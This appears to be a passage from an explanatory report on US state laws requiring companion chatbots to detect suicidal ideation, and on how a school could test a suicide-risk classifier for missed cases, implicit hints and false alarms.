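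The statute doesn't define "evidence-based", set a minimum recall, or specify whether a hint counts as expressing suicidal ideation. From July 2027, operators must report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. The report may contain only the listed information, so it can't include estimates of missed cases or false alarms.

The California Department of Public Health plans to use these reports to develop policy recommendations, but the referral counts will be hard to interpret. If the platform in the example switched to the lower cutoff and referred everyone it flagged, its referrals would nearly triple, from 10,812 to 30,884, but it would find only 11% more at-risk people.

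California added to these duties in September 2026 with Adam's Law, which concerns children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Most obligations begin in July 2027. Operators that allow children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, and must justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must either give the child a direct route to a crisis line or notify a linked parent, unless notifying the parent could put the child in serious danger. This duty starts only when the operator has recognised the threat, so a missed hint doesn't trigger it.

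Independent auditors will also have to document how operators tested their safety measures. The first audits are due by 2029, although operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An auditor could reasonably ask for results on implicit language, but the law doesn't require them.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require protocols for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Oregon requires "evidence-based methods" of detection, while Washington requires only "reasonable methods" (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both laws take effect in January 2027. In October 2026, New York enacted broader restrictions on how companion chatbots behave with children (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe'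 chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

Colorado has given the most detailed explanation of what counts as evidence-based. Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August define an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The examples include the C-SSRS and the PHQ-9's question about self-harm. A chatbot could meet this definition by asking users those questions, but a classifier that uses the C-SSRS's levels without its questions would need its own validation.

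Requiring sensitivity and specificity improves on California's undefined phrase, but the definition doesn't specify what kinds of message a test must include. The Verily filter scored very well on both measures using messages that mostly stated the crisis outright. Colorado issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect on 1 January 2027.

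Neither California law requires evidence on implicit language or on text from a new domain, and neither do the detection provisions Gluck quotes from Oregon and Washington. These laws wouldn't cover the school's inbox classifier anyway, because it is not a chatbot, but they might cover a school chatbot that students could treat as a companion. Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use, but has no such exemption for schools.

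### Testing a classifier on local messages

The school would therefore have to ask for this evidence itself. It should settle on the model, instructions and cutoff before the test, and make sure a counsellor can respond quickly if a reader finds a student at risk.

**Unflagged messages.** Checking only the flagged messages measures precision but not how many people the classifier misses. Staff also need to read a random sample of unflagged messages, though misses are hard to estimate this way when few messages come from people at risk. On the platform in the example, 86 of the 969,116 messages below the lower cutoff come from people at risk, so staff who read 3,000 of those messages at random would probably find none. As with the 600 Ash conversations, that result would leave a wide margin of error. It would be compatible with about 970 missed people, more than the 822 the classifier found.

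Staff can learn more by also sampling heavily from messages just below the cutoff they use. The 20,072 messages between the two cutoffs include 92 from people at risk, so reading a sample of 2,000 would find about nine. Multiplying that count by 20,072/2,000 gives an estimate of 90 missed people in that range. The random sample of lower-scoring messages is still necessary, because a classifier may give a short hint a very low score.

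A second source is the cases staff learn about without the classifier. If a parent or teacher reports that a student is suicidal, the school can check whether the student had written to the inbox and what score the message got. These students are still a biased sample, because someone noticed them.

If a language model labels the sample, results from Lyu and colleagues give a reason to check its labels. Their model judged 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource and marked 55 of them as still needing one. When asked only whether a resource was present, the same model answered correctly for 54 of those 55.

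Explicit and implicit messages need separate recall figures, because the platform's overall recall of 82% combines 97% on explicit messages with 60% on implicit ones. An observed recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 implicit cases, and about 18 with 30. At the example's rates, the school would receive two implicit messages from at-risk students a year, so it would need to pool results with many other schools or rely on a vendor that had done so. Staff could also write test messages, but they should report those results separately, since people may not hint the way staff imagine.

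The safe messages used for testing should be hard to tell from the risky ones. They should include messages from students who are sad but not suicidal or who are worried about a friend, as well as jokes and questions about the suicide-prevention assembly. A separate false-alarm rate for each kind would show which ones the classifier wrongly flags most often.

Schools can measure false alarms for different groups of students long before they have enough cases to measure recall. With 1,000 harmless messages from students who speak a particular dialect, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A group with a much higher rate would face more unwanted attention. Equal false-alarm rates wouldn't show that the classifier finds at-risk students equally well in every group.

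Slang changes, new students arrive and vendors update their models, so the school should repeat the test every year and after any update. That includes a change to a prompt, since new prompt wording accounted for most of the extra blocked replies in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. The test should use a fixed set of messages to detect changes in the classifier and a fresh sample to detect changes in how students write.

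**Outcomes.** Even a classifier that passes all of these tests might not help anyone. A district with 20 schools could introduce it to them in random order over two years and compare the schools that had it with those that didn't yet. Suicide deaths would be far too rare to compare, but the district could measure how long students at risk waited for a reply, whether they accepted help, how they felt about being contacted, and whether they wrote to the school again.
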